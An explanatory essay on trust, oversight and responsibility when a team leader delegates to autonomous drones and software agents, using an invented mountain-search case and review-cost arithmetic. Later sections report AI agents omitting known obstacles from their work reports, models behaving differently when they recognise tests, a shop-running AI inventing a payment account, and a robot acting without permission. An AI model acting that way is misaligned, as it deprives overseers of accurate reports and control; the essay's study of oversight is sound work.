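# Trust and responsibility when a human team leader delegates decisions to autonomous machines

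## What does a team leader hand over to a machine, and what do they keep?

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that work toward a shared aim and depend on each other's actions. In many such teams, one person is the leader, who sets the aims, holds authority over the machines and has to answer for what the team does. The machines choose and carry out much of the work without needing the leader to approve each step. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers all study these teams, and they often use the same words for different things.

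When a team leader delegates a task to a machine, she gives it some freedom to decide how to do the task but keeps overall authority. Managers and officers have always delegated to people in this way. A human subordinate can usually explain why he did what he did and take the blame if he did it badly, whereas a machine cannot take blame, and sometimes nobody can find out why it acted as it did.

Armed forces have planned for some years for human-led teams that include autonomous machines. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes Skyborg, a US Air Force programme for flying cheap autonomous drones as partners to crewed fighter jets, and the Army's interest in supply convoys where soldiers ride in the lead truck and unmanned vehicles follow. In offices, software agents (programs that carry out many steps of work towards a goal) ask their users for approval as they go. *AI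 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it. In transport, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) works through a fictitious fatal collision between a crewless ship in autonomous mode and a crewed vessel. The stakes in these settings differ, but in each one a person has authority over a machine that makes particular choices itself.

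### An invented case: the mountain search

In a hypothetical case, a coordinator leads the search for a walker missing in the mountains. She has two human rescuers on foot, four drones, and a planning program that divides the ground among all six and updates the plan as reports come in. She has set the aim of finding the walker and staying with him until the rescuers arrive. She has also set a search area and a battery reserve, and given the drones permission to land where the ground allows. She can recall any drone with one key.

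One drone finds the injured walker, lands beside him without seeking human approval, and injures a bystander. The log contains the camera images, the position and the command to land, but nobody can say why the drone chose that spot.

Four parties might have to answer for the injury: the coordinator, the rescue service that employs her, the company that made the drones, and the firm that installed them and connected them to the planning program.

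### From tool to teammate

In an older kind of search, the coordinator would have sent each drone to a square on the map, waited for the result, and then sent the drone to the next square. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) treats this as the simplest human-machine team. One person gives tasks to deterministic subsystems, which respond to the same instruction in the same way, and that person does all the adapting. Because she can reliably predict what each machine will do, she accepts responsibility for the consequences of her instructions.

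The arrangement breaks down when tasks need reassigning faster, and in greater numbers, than a person can manage, so reassignment has to be automatic. The system moves tasks and resources among its members, including the humans, and the leader no longer picks which drone does what. If the planning program learns from data, its allocation depends on an assessment of circumstances that she did not make. If the drones also learn, one of them may respond to an order in a way that neither she nor the program would have predicted. The same paper nevertheless keeps a single human Team Leader responsible for everything the team does, including the adaptations she no longer makes, and most of the problems in this field start with that responsibility.

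In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference between automation and autonomy with the example of a pilot. He treats a sophisticated autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls, and sets heading and altitude much as he might choose a floor in a lift. But he would likely recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his trusted wingman. His life depends on a machine in both cases, but he can easily verify what the autopilot does, while he has to cede control to the drone and believe that it will protect him. They also concede that the line between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder", since they consider all machines deterministic underneath.

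Researchers use the term "human-AI team" for different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) narrowed 552 search results to 53 papers with experiments on human-AI teams and found five distinct types. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI system flew reconnaissance. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of this literature concerns the type Hughes and Habli call an assistant, in which one person and one machine take turns and the person always starts. Findings from such experiments may not carry over to a leader with six subordinates and a program that reshuffles them, and Hughes and Habli doubt how far results transfer between types of team.

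Some scholars would not call machines "teammates" at all. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as an extension of its user. Ben Shneiderman, who shares Engelbart's view today, wants "supertools" rather than teammates. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) adds the moral objection that machines cannot share in a team's fortunes as people do, because they have nothing to lose and punishment does not deter them. Critics cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) worry that talk of collaboration gives machines credit that belongs to people. Such talk could also shift blame from people to machines.

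These objections have force against anyone who thinks of the drone as a junior colleague, but much less if "teammate" just means a machine that chooses and carries out actions within a delegated task without approval of each step. That definition implies nothing about the machine's moral standing.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker* also reviews automation research, which offers a more practical test. People working with a machine must be able to see what it is doing, predict its next step and give it directions. The coordinator could follow the drone on her map and could have recalled it, but she could not predict where it would land.

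### Approving, watching, setting limits

Engineers call the leader's side of this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe people who set initial conditions for a computer, monitor it and adjust it from time to time, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and effectors. They liken the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience, which is a fair first answer to what a leader keeps.

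How much a team leader keeps in practice depends on her role when the machine acts. The debate on weapons has strongly influenced the usual terms for these roles. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) distinguished three kinds of weapon. Those with a human "in the loop" use force only on a human command, those with a human "on the loop" have an operator who can override them, and those with the human "out of the loop" need no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives much the same definitions for current American defence usage.

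Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the spatial picture unhelpful and focus instead on what the person's action causes. Someone who must approve each action works as a gate, because nothing happens without her. Someone who watches with a veto is more like a switch, because the process runs by default and she can stop or divert it. A well-known scale of automation places these arrangements only one level apart: at the first level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human objects in time. If the human doesn't respond, the computer therefore does nothing at the first level but goes ahead at the second.

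Baum and Laux also recognise another kind of control, in which a person sets aims and limits in advance and is not watching when the machine acts. In their account, she controls the range of permitted actions, provided she sets the limits for a particular deployment and can revise them in light of what happens. In the older vocabulary, she may count as out of the loop. Their account seems right for the mountain search. The coordinator's decision to let the drones land bears on the injury, even though she had no part in choosing the spot.

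One person can hold all three positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though the driver may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. The coordinator might have to approve any flight beyond the search area, and might monitor the routes, ready to press the recall key. The landing took only seconds, so she had a formal veto but no time to use it, and her real control over that action came from the limits she had set.

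People who deploy software agents already hand over some decisions and keep others for human approval. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", written specifications under which programs write and test software with little prompting, and found a human approval step in 36 per cent of them. The approvals clustered around actions that were destructive or involved money, outside systems or software in live use.

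### Trust, trustworthiness and opacity

A coordinator who leaves landings to a drone is trusting it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the standard definition of trust, which comes from research on organisations. It defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The part about monitoring and control matters most for delegation, because a leader who checks every move has little need of trust.

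Mayer and colleagues distinguished trusting someone from being able to predict what they will do. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his staff will not risk bringing him any. Their definition was also meant for people, since it covers trust in another party whom one perceives as acting with volition. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* nevertheless applies it to machines, which reduces trust to an expectation about performance. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues that engineers who do this tend to replace vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, which they can express as probabilities, and so lose sight of the person who gets hurt.

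Mayer and colleagues' account is also hard to apply to the mountain search. It describes someone who accepts a risk to herself, but the coordinator accepted one mainly on behalf of others, and the bystander had not agreed to rely on anything.

Trust is the leader's attitude toward the system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* adopts a definition of trustworthiness as the demonstrable likelihood that the system will behave as designed, whatever the conditions. Good luck is therefore not enough, because someone must be able to show evidence of that likelihood. Konaev and colleagues note that people leave capable machines unused when they trust them too little, and rely too heavily on limited or untested ones when they trust them too much. Trust that rises and falls with the machine's reliability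 at the task in hand is called calibrated trust.

Calibration is harder when a system is opaque, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that with neural networks and machine learning, even the developers may be unable to predict everything a system will do. Porter and colleagues explain that this is because such systems reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so. An engineer who inspects the drone's software, for example, may find no written rule for choosing a landing spot.

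Opacity is different from unreliability, since a drone could land safely for years without anyone understanding how it makes decisions. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* nonetheless holds that people can trust a machine only if they can understand its responses and accept them as reasonable, even when they did not expect them. People disagree about whether a long safe record could replace that understanding.

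### What it means to be responsible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, retold in Johnson's *Responsibility*, to show how many things "responsible" can mean. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the ship's loss. He blamed the winter storms, but one court found him criminally responsible, another held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. Hart's captain carries every kind of responsibility, but in the mountain search they don't all fall on one party.

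Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. The coordinator has it for the whole search, including the landings. Cane (2016) argues in *Role Responsibility* that in public institutions it depends on authority and power rather than on a person's mental or physical capacities. If so, she remains responsible for the landings even though she does not understand the landing software. The drone has no such duties. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can have tasks, but they argue that it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act differently.

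Causal responsibility concerns how far someone's conduct made a difference to the outcome. Porter and colleagues set a low threshold, counting as a cause any necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The coordinator's permission to land, the maker's software, the installer's settings and the bystander's decision to stop may all pass that test. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, and warn that a person formally assigned full duties may contribute very little to what the machine does. Blame is a separate matter. In Johnson's example, a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack causes a crash but may have done nothing wrong.

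A person is morally responsible for something if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a paper about military teams, Devitt (2022) says a person is blameworthy only if they knew the situation, were able to intervene, and had real agency over the decision. Ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed. The coordinator did not choose the landing spot and had only seconds to object, so under these conditions she seems blameless for the landing itself. She might still deserve blame for the permission if she gave it carelessly.

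Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to face consequences for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum that can question and judge the actor. An inquiry can summon the coordinator, who can explain why she let the drones land unsupervised but not why this one landed where it did. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, as Johnson notes, a company may have to pay for a defect in its product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

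So the coordinator may hold the duty and owe the explanation while the manufacturer pays compensation and nobody deserves blame. Each of the four parties has a defence. The coordinator could not have foreseen the spot. Her employer may reply that it trained her properly, the manufacturer that the drone passed its tests, and the installer that it followed the manufacturer's instructions. Human Rights Watch considered a similar list for autonomous weapons and thought it would arguably be unfair to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable, and impossible to punish the robot. If every defence succeeds, the case is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. The coordinator would still have to face the inquiry, and a court could still order somebody to compensate the bystander.

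## When is it reasonable to trust a machine whose reasoning cannot be inspected?

Whether the coordinator was careless in letting the drones land depends on what she had reason to believe about them beforehand.

### Trust that fits the machine

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches a machine's reliability. It adds two refinements, resolution and specificity, that matter to anyone with several machines. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. A leader with poor resolution trusts a drone that botches one landing in ten about as much as a drone that botches one in a thousand. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or occasion rather than to the machine as a whole. The coordinator might rightly trust the drones' cameras but not their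 landings, or their landings at noon but not at dusk.

Calibrated trust does not have to be high. A leader has calibrated her trust well if she knows that her drones land badly and therefore requires her approval before they land.

### Reliable, capable, sincere, ethical

People who call a machine trustworthy may have different qualities in mind. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words about trust, and in 2021 sorted those words into four groups, which they labeled as reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. They call reliability and capability performance trust, and sincerity and ethics moral trust. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies their scheme to opaque systems, mainly military ones. A system is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if people can expect it to do the task consistently and in varied conditions.

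Wood gives the example of a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them every time, but takes no account of civilians nearby. A rival system is less reliable at striking but better on ethics, because its designers built in restraint. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which of the two is more trustworthy overall. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit would value.

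The search drone could have just as uneven a profile. It may find lost walkers in fog as well as in sunshine, which makes it capable and reliable as a searcher. If its landing software considers the slope of the ground and the distance to the walker but ignores other people, it does badly on the ethical dimension. This flaw would not show in its search record until someone was in the way when it landed. Sincerity concerns what the drone reports. A message that the landing area is clear would be misleading if the camera had covered only half of it.

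Calling a drone "sincere" or "ethical" describes how its designers built it and does not imply that it has a conscience. Wood admits that calling a machine ethical is awkward, and he finds it unclear how an AI system could be sincere at all.

### The case for explanations

One response to opacity is to demand explanations. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* makes understanding a condition of trust. Engineers in explainable AI try to provide that understanding by having a system give reasons along with its output. The drone might shade the coordinator's map to show which ground it has classified as flat and empty. If she knew that someone was standing there and had time to act, she could stop the landing. An inquiry could later use the same record.

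Wood doubts that explanations can do so much to justify trust, because an explanation can be as opaque as the system it describes and helps only someone who already trusts the explanation. He also thinks a system whose explanations are sometimes wrong may lose more trust than one that never offered any, because users take the lack of explanations as an honest sign that they must judge for themselves. He thinks explanations could still help a person who already knows the system well, though they could also give her a false sense of security.

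Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that people have limited attention, and that too much information can tire them until they hand the work to the machine, along with their feeling of responsibility for it. They therefore expect that information alone will not keep trust calibrated in the long run. They want machines to communicate their limits when those limits matter, rather than in terms of use. A warning about an unseen patch of ground just before a drone lands would do this better than a full account of its landing software. Chiou and Lee are still turning the idea into a scoring method, which they have not yet tested on people.

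### Handlers and working dogs

The other response is to rely on experience with the machine. Wood, who argues that trust "does not demand transparency", imagines an opaque military system that engineers have tested in a great many conditions. It has always worked as intended and held back when the target was unclear. He argues that people could reasonably call it capable, reliable and even ethical without seeing how it works. People already trust one another in all four of Malle and Ullman's senses, although they cannot see into each other's minds.

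Wood attributes much of this trust to familiarity. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders can sense that something is wrong with their vehicles before they can say what it is. He therefore proposes that people who work with opaque systems think of themselves as handlers rather than users, as soldiers do with combat assault dogs.

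Before the machine enters service, a handler attends its training, learns what data was used, watches its mistakes and tries to trick it into making more. In the field, she decides whether conditions allow her to let it act on its own, and she can refuse. Afterwards, she helps the technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. Wood also holds her responsible for what the system does, which other philosophers dispute.

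By this standard, most people in charge of machines are not yet handlers. Wood says that nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey. Similarly, if the rescue service bought ready-made drones and gave the coordinator a one-day course on the controls, she would know how to fly them but not what makes them fail.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Wood himself lists several differences between dogs and machines. A fault in networked machines can spread to many of them at once, unlike one dog's bad habit. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while machines make them because of programming errors, bad training data or enemy interference, so a handler must look for different warning signs. A machine's mistake may also point to a wider defect, whereas a dog's is usually specific to one situation. Handlers can also become too attached. Wood cites a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier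 who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

His comparison with other people has another weakness. Nobody inspects a colleague's brain, but people know a lot about how other people fail. They recognise tiredness, fear and vanity, partly because they have felt them. They can also infer one ability from another. Anyone who has watched a guide lead a party across a glacier at night will assume that the guide can read a map. Long experience with dogs supports similar but less secure inferences.

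Those inferences often fail for AI models. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe models that perform at expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple, an unevenness they call jaggedness. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives the example of an AI system that ran a small shop for staff at the AI company Anthropic. It sometimes told customers to send payment to an account it had made up, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. A manager used to human shopkeepers might expect pricing mistakes, but would not think to check for false beliefs about having a body.

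Familiarity with a machine is still useful, but a leader has to acquire it task by task, because good landings on grass are weak evidence that a drone will land well on scree. Unlike a dog, which is the same animal in autumn as it was in spring, a drone can have its software replaced overnight by the manufacturer, and the leader must then become familiar with it again.

A handler can also be confident without knowing how an animal or machine will behave. Wood says in a note that owners who know their pets well can tell when something is wrong but do not always predict their behaviour well, and that prediction takes at least some technical knowledge. He calls his account of how handling would work in practice a sketch. A leader who wants to rely on a machine's record needs some way to tell how long that record must be.

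### When checking is worth its cost

The value of checking a machine's decisions depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a landing goes wrong if nobody reviews it, and *d* the probability that a review catches the problem in time. Let *L* be the harm from a failed landing and *c* the cost of one review, including the delay to the search. A review prevents an average harm of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

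*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If *d* = 0.6, *L* = 5,000 and *c* = 10, with harm and cost in the same unit, then *d* × *L* is 3,000. Review is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10/3,000, or about 0.33 per cent, which means that more than about one landing in 300 goes wrong.

In this calculation, a track record is evidence about *p*, while a good explanation mainly raises *d* because it lets the reviewer see what is wrong. Such an explanation makes supervision more useful but doesn't remove the need for it. If a better display raised *d* from 0.6 to 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.22 per cent, so review would be worthwhile even for a somewhat safer drone.

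A careless reviewer, by contrast, raises the failure rate above which reviews are worthwhile. Suppose the coordinator has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and catches only one bad landing in five. The threshold then rises to 1 per cent, so a drone that fails in 0.8 per cent of landings would no longer justify her reviews, although it is no safer than before. Before a manager abolishes a check because it achieves nothing, he should find out whether the machine is reliable or the reviewer is missing its failures.

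The calculation also leaves out who bears the harm. It weighs the bystander's injury against minutes saved for the walker, but it cannot show whether the coordinator may impose that risk on someone who never agreed to it.

### How much a clean record proves

If each landing fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean landings in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Nobody knows *p* exactly, and a record without failures does not make it zero. Statisticians therefore calculate the failure rate at which a clean run that long would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. For small *p*, that rate is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean landings they can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is no higher than about that figure. They call this the rule of three.

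The drone needs about 900 clean landings (898 by the exact formula) to bring that limit down to 0.33 per cent. After 300 clean landings, its failure rate could still be 1 per cent, and at that rate each review would save 30 and cost 10. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the harm, as the table shows for *d* = 0.6 and *c* = 10.

| Harm from one failure | Failure rate below which review stops paying | Clean trials needed |
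|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3% | about 90 |
| 5,000 | 0.33% | about 900 |
| 50,000 | 0.033% | about 9,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.0033% | about 90,000 |

A rescue service could run 900 test landings but could hardly run 90,000. Where a failure might kill someone, the trials an ordinary user can run will therefore rarely justify dropping an easy and effective review.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. If one landing in ten in real searches takes place near other people, and the drone fails in 5 per cent of those landings and never elsewhere, then 0.5 per cent of all landings would fail, which is above the threshold. Tests on an empty field would show no failures however long they went on. Reviewing every landing would save an average of 15 per landing at a cost of 10, but reviewing only the landings near people would save an average of 150 per landing reviewed. Someone who had watched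 the tests and noticed that the field was always empty would know where to insist on approval, so familiarity of Wood's kind can provide information that a count of successes leaves out.

The trials must also be independent. If four drones with the same software each land 225 times on the same patch of grass in the same light, they have repeated a few tests many times.

Changing the model also invalidates the bound, because the old trials tested a different system. An engineer can sometimes show that an update to conventional software does not touch the landing code, and so keep the earlier evidence, but it is much harder to show that anything in an opaque learned system stayed the same. People who rely on a track record instead of an explanation therefore have to rebuild that record after each update, or at least retest the behaviour that matters most.

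### How current AI agents fare

Software agents have recently improved quickly but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25 per cent when writing code to run and serve models.

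A manager who knew only the average would trust these agents too much with the serving code and too little with the monitoring tasks. By the formula, a review that costs 10 and catches 60 per cent of failures is worth doing if a failure would cost more than about 80 on the monitoring tasks, or about 22 on the serving code. These thresholds are rough, since an agent that gets stuck and needs help has not necessarily done any harm.

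The rates also change quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so the figures do not isolate the gain in ability. Either way, a view of the agents that a manager formed in March would have been badly out of date by October.

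A leader's count of failures depends partly on what the machines report. In November, OpenAI released two new models, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the safety document that accompanied them. Both models did about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent that can't open a file might work around the gap and leave it out of its report.

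In Malle and Ullman's terms, this is a weakness in sincerity, and it can exist alongside great capability. It also makes the manager's calculated bound too low if she counts unreported failures as successes. She needs some evidence besides the agent's own account, such as the files themselves. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in trials than in use.

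### After a machine acts without approval

In most experiments on trust between people and robots, trust falls sharply after a mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment on physical collaboration in which trust rose gradually while the robot worked well and dropped by a larger amount after each error. Researchers have tested whether apologies, denials, explanations or promises restore trust, with mixed results. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Esterwood and Robert's finding that none of the four fully restored people's view of a robot as trustworthy after three violations of trust.

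Acting without permission is a different kind of failure from doing a task badly. Kroon (2025) studied it in a simulated search and rescue mission for *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Thirty people from Kroon's social network each led two software robots. One robot followed orders, and the other explored on its own but had to ask the leader before calling on the first for help. About four minutes into the mission, the exploring robot called on the helper without asking. It then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also gave up some of its autonomy, and they got a button that blocked it from using the helper.

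Neither remedy stopped trust from falling. In the group that received only the promise, average trust fell from about 66 before the incident to 60 just after it and 59 at the end. In the group with the button, it fell from 64 to 62 and then 55. The fall over time was statistically significant, but the difference between the two remedies was not. Six of the fifteen people who had the button never pressed it.

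The thesis is weak evidence about what caused the fall in trust. Every participant experienced the unauthorised act, so there was no comparison group to show how trust would have developed without it. The simulation also slowed down badly as the mission went on, and participants complained about sluggish robots and a confusing chat window. One participant believed the robots had followed all his or her decisions. Another wrote that "it also felt as if control could be taken from me at any time", which is closer to the reaction the experiment was meant to produce.

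Trust in a machine can recover after it makes mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) found that people's ratings of a robot that helps with bathing fell after its first errors, then returned almost to their starting level even though the errors continued. The cause is unclear, but participants may have thought the errors minor. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, willingness to give the robot another try was 90 per cent after one failure and 63 per cent after two.

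Many of these studies treat recovered trust as a success, but whether it is one for a team leader depends on whether the machine has improved. If an apology raises her trust while the failure rate stays the same, her trust is less calibrated than before. The same may have been happening to the bathing robot's users. Giving people evidence they can check is a safer way to repair trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* found that, on tasks where the robot gathered information, trust recovered better when the robot backed up its answers. The paper suggests providing photographs of the workspace and confidence scores. It also proposes that repeated errors should automatically switch a robot to a mode where it asks for human confirmation.

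*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) makes a similar proposal, but adds that some situations call for more trust than a robot can or should have, even if it has done nothing wrong. The team should then move decisions back to a person. The arithmetic also supports doing this after a failure. Suppose the drone that hurt the bystander had previously made 900 clean landings. With one failure in 901 landings, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.33 to about 0.53 per cent, which is too high to justify dropping review. The drone would need roughly 500 more clean landings to bring the limit back down, provided nobody changed the software. If the maker did change it, the count would start again.

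Unlike Kroon's robot, the search drone broke no rule, because the coordinator had given it permission to land. Her first remedy is to narrow that permission, and a promise from the drone to behave better would add nothing.

### Whether one failure counts against the others

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways people respond when one part of a system fails. With component-specific trust, a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails loses trust in the cruise control alone. With system-wide trust, the driver also starts to doubt the car's other automated functions.

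Experiments differ on whether one machine's failure lowers people's trust in others. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, airline passengers lost trust in an aircraft's other automated devices after a failure of its oxygen masks, in most cases nearly as much as in the masks themselves. But according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, one unreliable drone did not significantly lower experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones beside it. Expertise may explain the difference, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways. Participants in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) had a favourite among their robots, usually the one that moved alongside them, but also thought of the robots as a single system.

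Whether the pilots' response is right depends on why the machine failed, even though it looks more sophisticated. The passengers had no good reason to doubt devices that were logically independent of the masks. The search drones are not independent in that way if they all run the same landing software. A broken sensor on one drone gives little reason to doubt the others, but a flaw in how the software treats bystanders would affect all four, and Wood's warning about networked systems applies. Until somebody finds out which fault caused the failure, the coordinator should require approval for every drone's landings, but she has no reason yet to stop using their cameras.

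## Can one person keep proper watch over several machine teammates?

If the coordinator has to approve every landing, four drones can interrupt her at any moment. She is also talking to two rescuers by radio and reading the planning program's updates. Her approval protects bystanders only if she has enough attention left to judge each request.

### A veto without the time to use it

Suppose she lets the drones land freely but watches them on a screen, ready to press the recall key. She looks at each drone for 15 seconds, so a full round takes a minute. A landing lasts ten seconds, and she needs five of them to see what is happening and react. She can therefore stop a landing only if she is looking at that drone when it starts to descend, or turns to it within the next five seconds. Even if her concentration never lapses, she can stop only one landing in three. With two drones she could stop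 two in three, and with one drone all of them.

A coordinator who supervises several drones will have lapses in concentration. People who supervise machines tend to lose situational awareness, the knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A coordinator who flies a drone herself knows where it has been and how the wind is pushing it, but if she turns to it after ten minutes of watching others, she has to work that out from the screen. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that passive monitoring, in which people do little but click buttons, makes them complacent and gradually reduces this awareness. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator monitored several machines under time pressure or in cluttered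 conditions.

Automation bias takes two forms. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The coordinator might not check a landing area because no warning appeared on her map. In errors of commission, people follow a machine's advice despite other evidence against it. For example, she could follow its advice to send a rescuer across a slope that her map marked as unsafe.

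*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review them. Repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This can continue for a long time without anything going wrong, so a clean record is poor evidence that a supervisor is supervising properly.

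People may also check too little for rational reasons. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker with no psychological bias who weighs the private cost of checking against the private benefit. The previous section's arithmetic gives a simple version. Suppose that 1 per cent of a machine's actions go wrong, each failure costs the organisation 5,000, and a review costs 10. The organisation gains from reviews by anyone who would catch more than 20 per cent of failures. If the worker bears only half the harm but the whole cost of reviewing, she gains only if she would catch more than 40 per cent. A drop from 41 to 39 per cent in the share she would catch would therefore take her from checking everything to checking nothing.

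### How many drones can she handle?

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can run with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a machine can run unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

If a drone can fly for four minutes without help and each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out is 4/1 + 1 = 5. While one drone flies unattended, the coordinator has time to help four others, and the added one counts the first drone. Four drones therefore seem to leave her some spare time.

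The formula assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. In a real search, two may need it at once and then none for several minutes. A standard queueing model, in which both times vary randomly around their averages, gives the time a drone waits before she attends to it. She also needs time to switch her attention from one drone to another. If that takes 30 seconds, each intervention lasts a minute and a half and the fan-out drops to 4/1.5 + 1, or about 3.7.

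| Drones | Average wait with no switching time | Average wait with 30 seconds to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 4 | 48 seconds | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 5 | 1 minute 15 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

With four drones, half a minute of switching time more than doubles the wait. The model also leaves out the two rescuers, who will not want to wait while the leader deals with a drone.

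A more basic problem is that fan-out covers only the occasions when a machine needs help and the leader knows it. The drone that injured the bystander never called for help. The rescue service may be able to use a fan-out of five to estimate how many drones she can keep usefully busy, but not how many she can watch for mistakes. To estimate that, the service would have to define unattended time as how long a drone can be left alone before it might do something dangerous. If that were 30 seconds near a busy footpath, the fan-out would be 1.5, which in practice means one drone.

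### What people approve

The most detailed figures on supervision come from software agents, because they record each permission request and the user's answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But many users have stopped looking at the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

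The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users may have learned what the agent does well, which could make their trust better calibrated than a beginner's. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

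To find out how carefully people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

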